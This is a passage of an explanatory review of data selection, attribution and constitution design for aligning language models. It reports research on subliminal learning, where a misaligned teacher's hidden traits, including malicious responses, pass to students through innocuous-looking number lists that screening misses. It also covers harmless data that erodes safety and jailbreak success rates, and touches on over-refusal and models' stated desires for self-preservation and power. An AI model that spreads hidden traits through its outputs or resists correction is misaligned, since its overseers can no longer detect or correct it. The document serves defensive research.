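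In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built a direction from the difference between the model's answers before and after the stage, averaged over 150 such requests. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, and scored the pair by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction.

In most of the highest-scoring pairs, a compliant answer was marked as accepted and a refusal as rejected. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance. Twenty language models had written the dataset's answers, and removing everything by the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%.

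Goodfire compared the direction with a version of LESS and with ratings from GPT-5-mini. Both did better than the direction when only a few pairs were removed, but the direction did best when 30,000 were removed. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the cost of building the direction, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers per condition to each of 8,000 prompts.

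A person reading the highest-scoring pairs would see what was wrong with them, but other data can change a model's behaviour even when a reader would notice nothing wrong.

### Subliminal learning

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, follow the procedure Alex Cloud and colleagues used when they described subliminal learning in 2025. A teacher model, instructed to love owls, continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 30,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than it did before fine-tuning.

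The same thing can happen with worse traits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time after training on number lists from a misaligned teacher.

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same model, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that two follow-up studies found that the trait disappears when the system prompt, the standing instruction to the model, differs between training and testing. Liu and colleagues found that traits passed much less strongly between different models.

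Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between owls and certain numbers is based on meaning, as it would be if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of the shared starting model, which should have weakened a link based on meaning. Instead, the trait passed on 1.9 times as strongly in one model and 1.3 times as strongly in another. The link therefore seems to be partly an accident of the particular network, and a reader would have little chance of spotting it.

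### Which scorers detect a hidden trait

Content-based scorers are bad at detecting hidden preferences. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), keyword searches and GPT-4o found none of them in datasets that people and models had already screened.

Their own method averages the activations over a whole dataset, adds the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and observes how the answers change. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, as the percentage of answers that named the hidden favourite:

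| Hidden favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four, but it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and failed to predict the collapse for New York. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, so these were not quite blind predictions. The method scores only whole datasets, and every example in them came from the biased source. A few hundred such examples in a large mixture would be harder to detect.

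Hadley and Gultepe compared the untrained model's average activations on number lists from unbiased teachers and from teachers biased towards an animal, and found that the difference had no relation to the animal. Gradients worked better in some cases. When the researchers had biased the teacher by adding a direction for an animal to its activations, the average gradient on its lists pointed partly in that direction, clearly in a small Gemma model and less clearly in Llama. When they had biased the teacher with an instruction, gradients weren't useful either. Even where gradients worked, the researchers needed a set of candidate animals to check.

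A developer who already suspects a trait can measure how much more likely it makes each response. Liu and colleagues calculate a preference gap for a response $r$ to a prompt $p$:

$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{P(r \mid p, b)}{P(r \mid p, n_k)}.$$

Here $b$ is an instruction that produces the trait, and $n_1$ to $n_K$ are neutral instructions. The gap is the response's log-probability with $b$ minus its average log-probability with the neutral instructions. If a list of numbers has a log-probability of −20.0 with an instruction to love owls and an average of −20.5 with the neutral instructions, the gap is 0.5, so the list is about 1.65 times as likely with the owl instruction.

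For single responses, the gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of one training step. When Liu and colleagues sorted the responses into ten groups by gap and trained a model on each, a group's average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the model moved towards the trait. The effect on behaviour was less consistent. Qwen students trained on groups with larger gaps showed more of the trait, but the pattern was weak for Llama. The score is therefore better suited to choosing between batches of data than to picking out a few bad items.

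Two other methods do not require the developer to guess the trait. One, from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), automatically searches over wordings for a readable prompt that describes a dataset's hidden effect. In the standard number-list setting, the search reliably produced prompts that named the teacher's trait, while common search methods failed. It sometimes recovered the trait from data that had not passed it on to a student, so a positive result does not prove that the data will do harm.

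Egan and colleagues look at the trained models instead. They fine-tune copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. A hidden trait should shift every copy by about the same amount, while the shifts from useful skills should vary with the task. Suppose three datasets shift the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along one direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along another. Dividing each direction's average shift by the variance of its shifts ranks the first direction higher (150 compared with 0.56), even though the second has the larger average (6 compared with 1).

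This method recovered the animal preferences without labels, but the developer has to train on the data first and gets no scores for individual documents. The calculation also returns a direction even when no trait exists, so to check for one, someone has to amplify that direction in the model and read the model's output.

If a confidentiality dataset includes replies written by another model, the developer should record which model wrote them and whether it started from the same weights as the model in training. A model with an unwanted trait could pass it on through its replies, even if none of them reveals confidential information.

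### Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety training

Subliminal learning involves data from a model with an unusual trait, but ordinary instruction data can also have hidden effects. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, studied why fine-tuning on harmless instructions and answers can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They found that a small part of the data increased this compliance far more than a random sample of the same size. These examples contained nothing harmful, but the model's activations or gradients on them resembled those on harmful examples.

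*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by making it more compliant, meaning more inclined in general to do as the user asks. After such fine-tuning, a Llama model's activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its compliance had increased. *DataShield* therefore computes a direction from the difference between the model's activations when it complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them, and scores each training example by how far it shifts the model toward compliance. Standard toxicity filters miss examples that increase compliance, because a helpful answer to an innocent question contains nothing toxic.

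Reddy and colleagues applied a gradient score to a much larger dataset, the 939,343 examples of Tülu 3. To reduce computation, they calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and scored the whole dataset in about an hour on eight processors. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and trained three other small models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed the 20% that a language model had rated worst for safety.

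They tested the models with an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack succeeded this often:

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Without the 20% a language model rated worst | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| Without the 20% with the highest gradient scores | 37% | 30% | 41% |

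The models' other abilities stayed about the same. The rater was a language model with eight billion parameters and a rubric about unsafe content, so the comparison does not show how a stronger rater would do with a rubric about effects. But the two methods clearly measured different things. Filtering by the rater's scores removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three sets of maths problems, while filtering by the gradient score removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%.

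Reddy and colleagues read the removed examples and found relatively many failed attempts to run code and many simple tasks with direct answers. They suspect that direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but have not tested this by removing only those examples. Such a habit could be a problem for an assistant that has to keep secrets, and a developer might introduce it with maths problems that no relevance score for confidentiality would flag.

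## From scores to a training set

Once every document has a score, the developer needs a rule for selecting which ones to train on. Two rules can pick different documents from the same scores, especially if the target set covers several kinds of case.

### Two target questions and a budget of two

Suppose the target set for the confidentiality goal contains two questions. In question 1, a user asks the assistant to repeat a friend's diagnosis. In question 2, a user pretends to be a colleague to get hold of a client's file. A scorer compares both with three of the five items:

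| Item | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D: doctor's essay on keeping a secret | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A: article on professional secrecy | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B: article defining fraud | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The simplest rule is to keep every document whose best score meets a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 keeps D and A, while 0.55 keeps all three documents, so a threshold does not fix the size of the training set.

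A top-scores rule ranks documents by their highest score on any target example and keeps as many as the budget allows. The highest scores are 0.9 for D, 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. With a budget of two documents, the rule selects D and A, both because of their scores on question 1. Ranking by average score across the questions selects the same two, because A (0.65) and D (0.55) still score higher than B (0.35).

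Greedy round-robin goes through the target examples in turn and takes the best remaining document for each. It takes D for question 1, then B for question 2. With a budget of three documents, it would return to question 1 and take A.

Round-robin covers both questions, but it gives every target example an equal share of the training set, even when the example is badly chosen or its best available matches are poor. The fraud article, for instance, is the closest match for question 2 but might teach the assistant little about keeping secrets.

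### Neighbours, transport and near-duplicates

Other rules let target examples share documents. KNN-Uniform gives each target example one unit of weight, splits it equally among the $K$ nearest candidates, and keeps the candidates with the most total weight. If $K$ is 2, D and A each get half a unit from question 1, and B and A each get half a unit from question 2. A, the article on professional secrecy, ranks first with a full unit, and D and B tie for second. The rule favours documents that are fairly close to many target examples.

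KNN-KDE also corrects for near-duplicates. It estimates how crowded the space around each candidate is and gives less weight to candidates in crowded areas. If the pool held four near-copies of A, each would get roughly a quarter of the weight that A would get alone.

Optimal transport assigns weight to the target examples and moves it to the candidates. Longer moves carry a larger penalty, and a solver finds the plan with the smallest total penalty. The rule then keeps the candidates that receive the most weight. Nayak and colleagues propose unbalanced optimal transport, which does not require each candidate to receive a fixed amount, so irrelevant documents can receive almost none.

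A developer can also penalise repetition directly by choosing documents one at a time. If $S$ is the set chosen so far, a simple rule picks the candidate $x$ with the highest value of

$$s(x) - \lambda \max_{x' \in S} \cos(x, x'),$$

where $s(x)$ is the relevance score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose D is already in the set and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A near-copy of D with a score of 0.89 and a similarity of 0.98 to D gets 0.40. The article on professional secrecy, with a score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6, gets 0.50 and goes in first.

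*Data-DPO* (2026) describes a sequential rule of this kind that combines a learned estimate of what suits the target model, a quality rating, and the variety each new example would add. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) instead limits how similar the chosen examples may be to one another. Models trained on data chosen without this limit performed worse, but still better than models trained on all the data.

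### Separating the scores from the rule

Published comparisons often change the score and the selection rule together. Xia and colleagues introduced LESS with a top-scores rule and a budget of 13,533 examples, while Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ with round-robin selection, a different pool and a budget of 10,000. Readers of both papers cannot tell how much of either result comes from the rule.

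Nayak and colleagues varied the two separately. They selected 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000 instructions with responses from Tülu 2, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them, with three training runs per setting. The five target tasks were reasoning (BBH), programming (Codex), grade-school maths (GSM8K), reading comprehension (TydiQA) and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

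They first kept round-robin fixed and compared LESS gradients, RDS+ and an off-the-shelf text embedding. LESS gave the lowest loss on the target set for every task, while the other two sometimes did worse than random choice. This fits the earlier test with ten distance bands, where only gradient distance consistently tracked the loss. Test scores were more mixed. LESS did best on reasoning, reading comprehension and MMLU-Pro, but RDS+ did best on maths at every budget, and random choice was competitive on programming at larger budgets.

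The exact order near the top of the ranking seems to matter little. When Nayak and colleagues split the nearest of the ten bands into ten smaller ones, gradient distance still tracked the loss, but test results hardly differed. LESS also picked shorter examples than RDS+ and the embedding did, and the researchers suspect that longer examples helped those two methods catch up at larger budgets.

Next, they kept the LESS scores and changed the selection rule. Round-robin tended to give the best test results at small budgets, while unbalanced optimal transport and KNN-KDE did better at large ones. The top-scores rule did worst on three of the five tasks, perhaps because it chose examples close to only some of the target examples, as it did with D and A. Xia and colleagues had used this rule, so their results may understate how well LESS scores can work.

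### Newer models, another pool and smaller scorers

Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. Gradient distance still tracked the loss on the target set, but it predicted test results on reasoning and programming less well for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which had much longer pretraining relative to their size. Qwen3 did better on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning than after training on any of the selections. The pool may have contained too little that could improve the model, or test questions may have leaked into Qwen3's pretraining data. In either case, a comparison that leaves out the original model could make the least harmful selection look useful.

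Changing the pool had a larger effect. The researchers drew 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection used to fine-tune Olmo 3. LESS still predicted the loss on the target set, but RDS+ and the embedding often matched or beat it on reasoning, programming and maths. LESS kept its lead only on multilingual reading comprehension. No selection rule was consistently best, and the earlier pattern, in which round-robin worked better for small budgets and transport for large ones, disappeared. A developer therefore has to compare rules on the pool they plan to use. With Tülu 2 and Llama 3.2, selecting for all five tasks at once gave much the same results as selecting for each separately.

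They also tested whether a small model could do the scoring for Llama 2 7B. Selections based on gradients from two SmolLM models, each with 135 million parameters (about a fiftieth of Llama's size), matched or beat random choice on every task. At larger budgets, small scorers beat Llama 2's own gradients on three of the five tasks. But Pythia, with 160 million parameters, did no better than random on several tasks. More pretraining did not reliably make a better scorer. SmolLM2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and SmolLM on 600 billion, but each beat the other on some tasks.

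### Budgets and the random baseline

Random selection takes almost no computation and gives a varied training set. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, it usually did worse than targeted selection at small budgets but often matched it at larger ones, with both pools. The size of the target set helps explain this. The maths target set had only eight examples, so filling a budget of 10,000 by round-robin took 1,250 rounds, and the later picks were necessarily much poorer matches. If the budget equals the size of the pool, every rule selects the same documents.

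A random subset can also beat the whole pool. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports results, averaged over five runs, for random sets of 10,000 examples from three pools of 52,000 to 100,000. Across the pools, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 63.9 after training on the random sets and 62.2 after training on all the data. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did slightly worse with the random sets, averaging 44.2 against 45.6. A selection method that beats training on everything may therefore do so because its dataset is smaller.

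A developer can also combine top-scoring examples with random ones. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared training sets of only top-scoring examples with sets that were half top-scoring and half random. Its score estimates how much an example helps when added to a random set, so it may be less accurate when the set contains only top-scoring examples. The mixed sets did better in three of five instruction-tuning setups, and they also tended to do better at labeling names in text.

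### What the distance bound guarantees

Nayak and colleagues argue that all the rules they tested are approximate ways of making the selected set close to the target set. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other.

In the example with two questions, let the distance between a document and a question be 1 minus the score. For D and B, the closest pairing matches D with question 1 at a distance of 0.1 and B with question 2 at 0.4, an average of 0.25. For D and A, the distances are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.30. Round-robin's choice of D and B is therefore closer to the target set as a whole, although the top-scores rule picked the two documents with the highest individual scores.

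For a subset $S$, a target set $Q$ and a test set $T$, their first theorem gives the upper bound described earlier:

$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W_1(S, Q) + W_1(Q, T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \varepsilon + \tilde{\lambda}.$$

$L_T$ and $L_S$ are the average losses on the test set and the chosen subset, $\varepsilon$ allows for small samples, and $\tilde{\lambda}$ is large if no model trained on a subset of the pool would do well on all three sets. Choosing closer documents reduces the first term but may raise $L_S$.

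The theorem guarantees only a ceiling on the test loss, so a subset with a lower ceiling can still have a higher loss. For example, one subset could have a ceiling of 0.8 and a loss of 0.6, while another has a ceiling of 0.9 and a loss of 0.4. A lower ceiling is useful only if it is close to the real loss. The poor results for embedding distance show that a subset can be close to the target by that measure without giving a low loss.

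A second theorem puts an upper limit on how much the closest possible subset can gain over a random one. The main term that depends on the budget is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the budget and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 shrinks this term by about 0.04%. The researchers note that the effective number of dimensions may be much lower, which would make the term shrink faster. But the limit also includes the distance between the whole pool and the target set, which does not depend on the budget, and the proof requires a strongly convex loss, with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. A developer therefore cannot use the limit to find the budget at which targeted selection stops being worthwhile.

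### Choosing preference pairs

Selection is different for the answer pairs used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), because an unclear or wrong label can push the model in the wrong direction even if both answers are on topic. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, into three parts by the gap between the two answers' ratings. Pairs with larger gaps produced better models under ordinary DPO, but the paper argues that pairs with small gaps can still be useful with a different training method.

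A single rating can also hide disagreement about what makes an answer good. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, used labels for separate qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each pair had a label for only one quality, chosen at random. The researchers trained a small model to estimate which answer was better on the others, with corrections for its tendency to favour long answers. For a pair $z$ with a label for quality $k$, the preference divergence is

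$$\text{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k' \ne k} \Delta r_{k'}(z),$$

where $\Delta r_{k'}(z)$ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the answer marked as better also looks better on quality $k'$. If the three other estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, the divergence is −1.4, and the pair is a good candidate for training. If they are −0.7, 0.2 and −0.6, it is 1.1, and the label conflicts with most of the other qualities. The rule keeps the pairs with the most negative values.

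Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept 30% of 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback and 50% of 18,010 from a second dataset, HelpSteer. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4. These are the percentages of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length:

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer | Qwen2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer |
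|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| All | 21.1 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| Random subset | 19.6 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Filtered by one overall reward model | 23.3 | 10.5 | 18.1 | 11.0 |
| Most negative divergence | 26.1 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 13.0 |

For Llama on UltraFeedback, selection and training together took 18.6 processor-hours, compared with 33.6 for training on the full dataset. When the researchers raised the share of conflicting pairs from 10% to 30%, the result from training on the full dataset fell from 21.1% to 16.4%, while the result from training on the selected data fell only from 26.1% to 24.7%.

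Selecting the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse than it had been before DPO. The same thing happened in a test on 30,000 pairs for writing sales scripts on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service. On a scale where 1 means as good as the original model, training on the 30% with the highest divergence scored 0.48, a random 30% scored 1.18, and the 30% with the most negative divergence scored 1.43. All the pairs together scored 1.33.

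The method assumes that the qualities are compatible and that conflicts mostly come from bad data, which may not be true for discretion. If a developer labels one pair in five for discretion and the rest for qualities related to helpfulness, an answer that rightly withholds a secret may look worse on all the qualities except discretion. The rule would then discard the pairs that teach the model to keep secrets.

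Choosing the highest scores can also be a mistake when the score is an influence estimate. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the influence of 5,000 pairs on a validation set and sorted them into three equal groups. They then continued DPO on each group, using two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Training on the low-influence pairs raised the loss on separate test pairs. The high-influence pairs lowered it at first, then raised it as the model overfitted to a narrow set of preferences. Only the middle group lowered it steadily, so the researchers recommend keeping only pairs with mid-range scores.

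Computing these influences for the larger model took about ten hours. Two other scores took five minutes together and selected many of the same pairs. One is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation set, and the other is how strongly the current model already prefers the better answer. Training on the 50 to 64% of pairs selected using both scores raised the average win rate by 13.58% over training on the full data. Some pairs helped one model and harmed another.

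In online DPO, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a judge labels selected pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs for which its implied preference is strongest. Across four models with up to seven billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over random choice and took about 20 times as long per cycle. The researchers suspect that the model's own fresh answers are already useful training material, which leaves little for selection to improve. They tested only this rule.

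The uncertainty rule did help in one unstable case. When Gemma 2B was trained to be harmless, choosing pairs at random lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. The uncertainty rule kept accuracy almost unchanged. Win rates did not reveal these losses, since with the weakest judge a model could win over 90% of comparisons and still lose more than ten points of general accuracy. A developer who selects pairs to make an assistant discreet therefore also has to check its general performance.

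## Choosing principles and legal articles for a constitution

In Constitutional AI, a language model applies written principles to decide which answer in a preference pair is better, so the developer chooses principles instead of labelling pairs. The principles need not appear in the training data, since they influence it through the answers that a model revises or prefers when prompted with them. A principle can therefore look highly relevant and still have no effect, for example if the model would have preferred the same answers without it.

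### How a principle affects training

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For the confidentiality goal, such a prompt might ask the assistant to repeat a friend's diagnosis. The loop has four steps:

1. The assistant answers, and perhaps repeats the diagnosis.
2. It receives a principle and criticises its answer under it, for instance by noting that the friend revealed the diagnosis in private.
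3. It rewrites the answer to remove the fault, then returns to the second step with another principle. Bai and colleagues produced four revisions per prompt.
4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

In a second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, whose scores serve as the rewards for reinforcement learning.

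Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for each stage and drew one at random each time. They describe the selection as ad hoc, and many of the revision principles were near-paraphrases of one another. Changing the number of principles had no noticeable effect on the revised answers' harmlessness scores. They kept all 16 because they expected the larger set to produce more varied answers, and because mixing principles seemed to make the preference model more robust.

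Drawing at random does little damage when nearly every principle is about harm in general, but a specific goal is different. If one principle in 16 concerns confidentiality, the chance that four independent draws include it is

$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^4 \approx 0.23.$$

About three-quarters of the prompts about secrets would go through all four revisions without it.

The wording of the principles may matter more than how many there are. After too much reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues' models scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation seemed to help, though they report this only as an impression.

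### Choosing principles before training

A developer can try to find better principles before training a model. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, collected 495 candidate items, including Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude, suggestions from the American public and statements from psychologists' surveys of human values. They cut the list to 185 without scoring the items. They left out a constitution that other researchers had edited together from the public's suggestions, and kept only the 20 suggestions with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement.

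A language model then rewrote each item, first as "The assistant should ..." and then as "Choose the response that ...", the form needed for a model to choose between two answers. The researchers checked all 185 items and corrected about one in nine. For example, one draft said the response should be one that "seems like a friend", although the original meant the assistant.

Llama 3 8B then chose between two replies in each of 1,800 conversations, taken from datasets that record which reply people preferred. It did this under each of the 185 principles, making 333,000 choices in total. On average, its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Average agreement for individual principles ranged from 51.1% for one against building a relationship with the user to 62.5% for one about caring for people close to the user.

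In the conversations about helpfulness, the principle "Choose the response that provides the better answer" had one of the highest rates of agreement with people (68.5%), even though it gives the model no guidance. Agreement with people is therefore a doubtful measure of what a principle adds. It is also a doubtful goal for confidentiality, since a user trying to get a secret will prefer the reply that reveals it.

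Positively worded principles matched human choices more often than negatively worded ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. If a negatively worded principle matches the human choice with a probability of 0.55, its odds are 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. A positively worded one would have odds of 1.22 × 1.27 = 1.55, which is a probability of about 0.61. Principles about character traits matched slightly less often than principles about behaviour, with an odds ratio of 0.95.

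But Kyrychenko and colleagues labelled existing principles as positive or negative rather than writing each one both ways. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, because many of the negative principles ask for caution or neutrality. A developer who rewrites "do not reveal secrets" as "keep secrets" may therefore not get the full gain.

### A graph that kept 15 of 58 principles

Kyrychenko and colleagues also developed a way to shorten a constitution that needs no human labels. They built a graph in which each principle is a node, and two principles have a stronger link when the choices made under them correlate more closely across conversations. If "protect private information" and "keep confidences" led the model to the same reply nearly every time, their link would be strong and one of them would be redundant.

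The researchers removed redundant principles and looked for clusters among the rest. They repeated the analysis on resampled data and kept the principles that almost always fell into the same cluster and were linked strongly enough to others. This reduced the 185 principles to 14. A separate run on the 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, using 300 conversations about harmlessness, kept 15.

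The graph measures whether a principle is distinct and stable, but cannot measure whether it is good. The 14 principles include two that the researchers call "Influence Maximization" and "Risk Embrace", which are odd choices for a constitution. The 15 include four with almost the same wording about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, but omit the constitution's two principles that mention privacy. A developer who wanted a discreet assistant would have to add those two back by hand.

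To test the shorter constitution, Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a Llama 3 8B model on 11,230 conversations. A principle determined which of two existing answers counted as better. One copy used principles drawn at random from all 58, and the other used only the 15 in the shorter constitution.

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
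| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Grade-school maths, GSM8K (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter constitution did clearly better on jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), somewhat better on exaggerated safety (refusing harmless requests) and slightly worse on misuse. A short constitution can evidently be enough, but the experiment gives less support to the graph itself, because the researchers trained only one model on each set and none on 15 principles picked at random.

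### The principles that the tuned models followed least

Kyrychenko and colleagues then checked how well the two tuned models followed each of the 58 principles. For each principle, Llama 3 8B chose between a tuned model's answers and the starting model's answers to 300 prompts. Averaged over the principles, it preferred the tuned models only 45.5% and 45.9% of the time. By this measure, the tuned models followed the constitution used to train them slightly less well than the starting model did, even though they did better on all three safety tests.

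These models were often worst at following the principles closest to people's preferences. A principle against giving the impression of medical authority agreed with people only 51.3% of the time, one of the lowest rates, but the model trained on all 58 principles won 62.0% of comparisons under it. A principle about respecting the user's rights to work, education and healthcare agreed with people 61.6% of the time in conversations about harmlessness, one of the highest rates, but the same model won only 34.3% of comparisons under it. In general, the models did well on negatively worded principles about caution and neutrality, and badly on positively worded ones about ethics and rights.

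Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models find specific prohibitions easier to follow than abstract aims such as benefiting humanity. Alternatively, training may simply have made the models more guarded. A guarded answer would do well under a principle against threats and aggression, where the model won 62.7% of comparisons, and badly under one promoting friendliness, where it won 25.7%.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. One of the 58 principles asks for the response that is "most harmless, helpful, and honest", and another lists the same qualities in a different order, asking for "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" one. The model trained on all 58 principles won 57.7% of comparisons under the first wording and 33.7% under the second. The answers were the same in both cases, and a 24-point gap is far too large to be chance with 300 prompts. The judge, Llama 3 8B, may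 have given most weight to whichever quality came first. Some of the apparent conflict between what people prefer and what the models follow could therefore come from how one small model responds to wording.

### Articles of the French Penal Code

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu et al., 2026) replaces the random draw with a lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorts each prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of a vulnerable person. Each theme is linked to articles of the French Penal Code that the researchers picked by hand, giving priority to those that define an offence in general terms. Of the 14 articles, six are for fraud, five are for violence, and each of the other themes has one.

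For a prompt about confidential information, the model receives Article 226-13, which resembles item A in the invented pool. The article punishes people who disclose confidential information they hold because of their position, profession or a temporary assignment. Item B, the article defining fraud, would normally not be selected. But if a user pretends to be a colleague to obtain a client's file, the classifier could assign both the confidentiality and fraud themes, making B relevant. A fixed ranking of articles by their relevance to confidentiality would not change with the prompt in this way.

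The model answers the prompt, criticises its answer in the light of the articles, and revises it once. For comparison, the researchers ran four rounds of the original Constitutional AI loop. They used 1,000 adversarial prompts, all of which fell within the five themes, and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer was harmful:

| Model | Original answers | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
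|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Statutory AI also took less than half as long per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when used as the judge, rated more answers as harmful but ranked the methods in the same order. People checked the classifier on 278 prompts, and its precision and recall were about 97% for confidential information and at least 82% for every category.

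Delage and colleagues used both methods to revise answers to the test prompts themselves and did not fine-tune any model, so the figures do not show what a model would learn from training on the revisions.

These results also don't isolate the effect of the choice of articles. The revision prompt for Statutory AI forbids anything that could encourage harmful acts, "even in a fictional or creative context", and demands a polite and empathetic tone. An instruction like that could make a model much better at resisting disguised requests, even without articles from the Penal Code. The Constitutional AI prompts were different and came with worked examples. A fairer test would keep the revision prompt fixed and compare the chosen articles with randomly chosen ones, or with the name of the theme alone. Delage and colleagues say that early evidence favours full articles over labels, especially for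 weaker models, but they leave the question open.

The test is also a poor measure of usefulness. The judges gave each method a second score, which was supposed to fall if an answer became purely evasive. In all twelve combinations of model, method and judge, this score and the share of harmful answers add up to exactly 100%, so usefulness appears never to have affected the totals. The test therefore misses an important way a discreet assistant can fail, by refusing to discuss medical matters at all.

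Harms outside the five themes get no legal articles. The themes covered about 80% of the original collection of prompts, and the rest included prompts about assisted murder, sexually explicit content and false historical events. Delage and colleagues present this as a limitation of a first trial. More themes would help, but someone would still have to anticipate each kind of harm and find a law about it.

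### One general principle or many specific ones

The opposite approach is to write one principle broad enough for every case. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested "do what's best for humanity", drawing at random from nine wordings of it. The paper compared this with four principles aimed at each of five traits: a model's stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and its tendency to take risks.

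Kundu and colleagues compared specific and general principles by training two preference models on the same questions and answer pairs, so only the principles behind the labels differed. The model trained with specific principles was slightly better at recognising statements that express the unwanted traits, while the one trained with general principles was better at recognising ordinary harmful answers, which neither set of principles mentioned.

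The general principle was weakest on statements about having an identity, where the preference models chose the desired answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suspect that this trait is too loosely connected to the good of humanity. The model must also be capable of applying a principle. Of five sizes of preference model, only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, recognised the traits well after training on the general principle.

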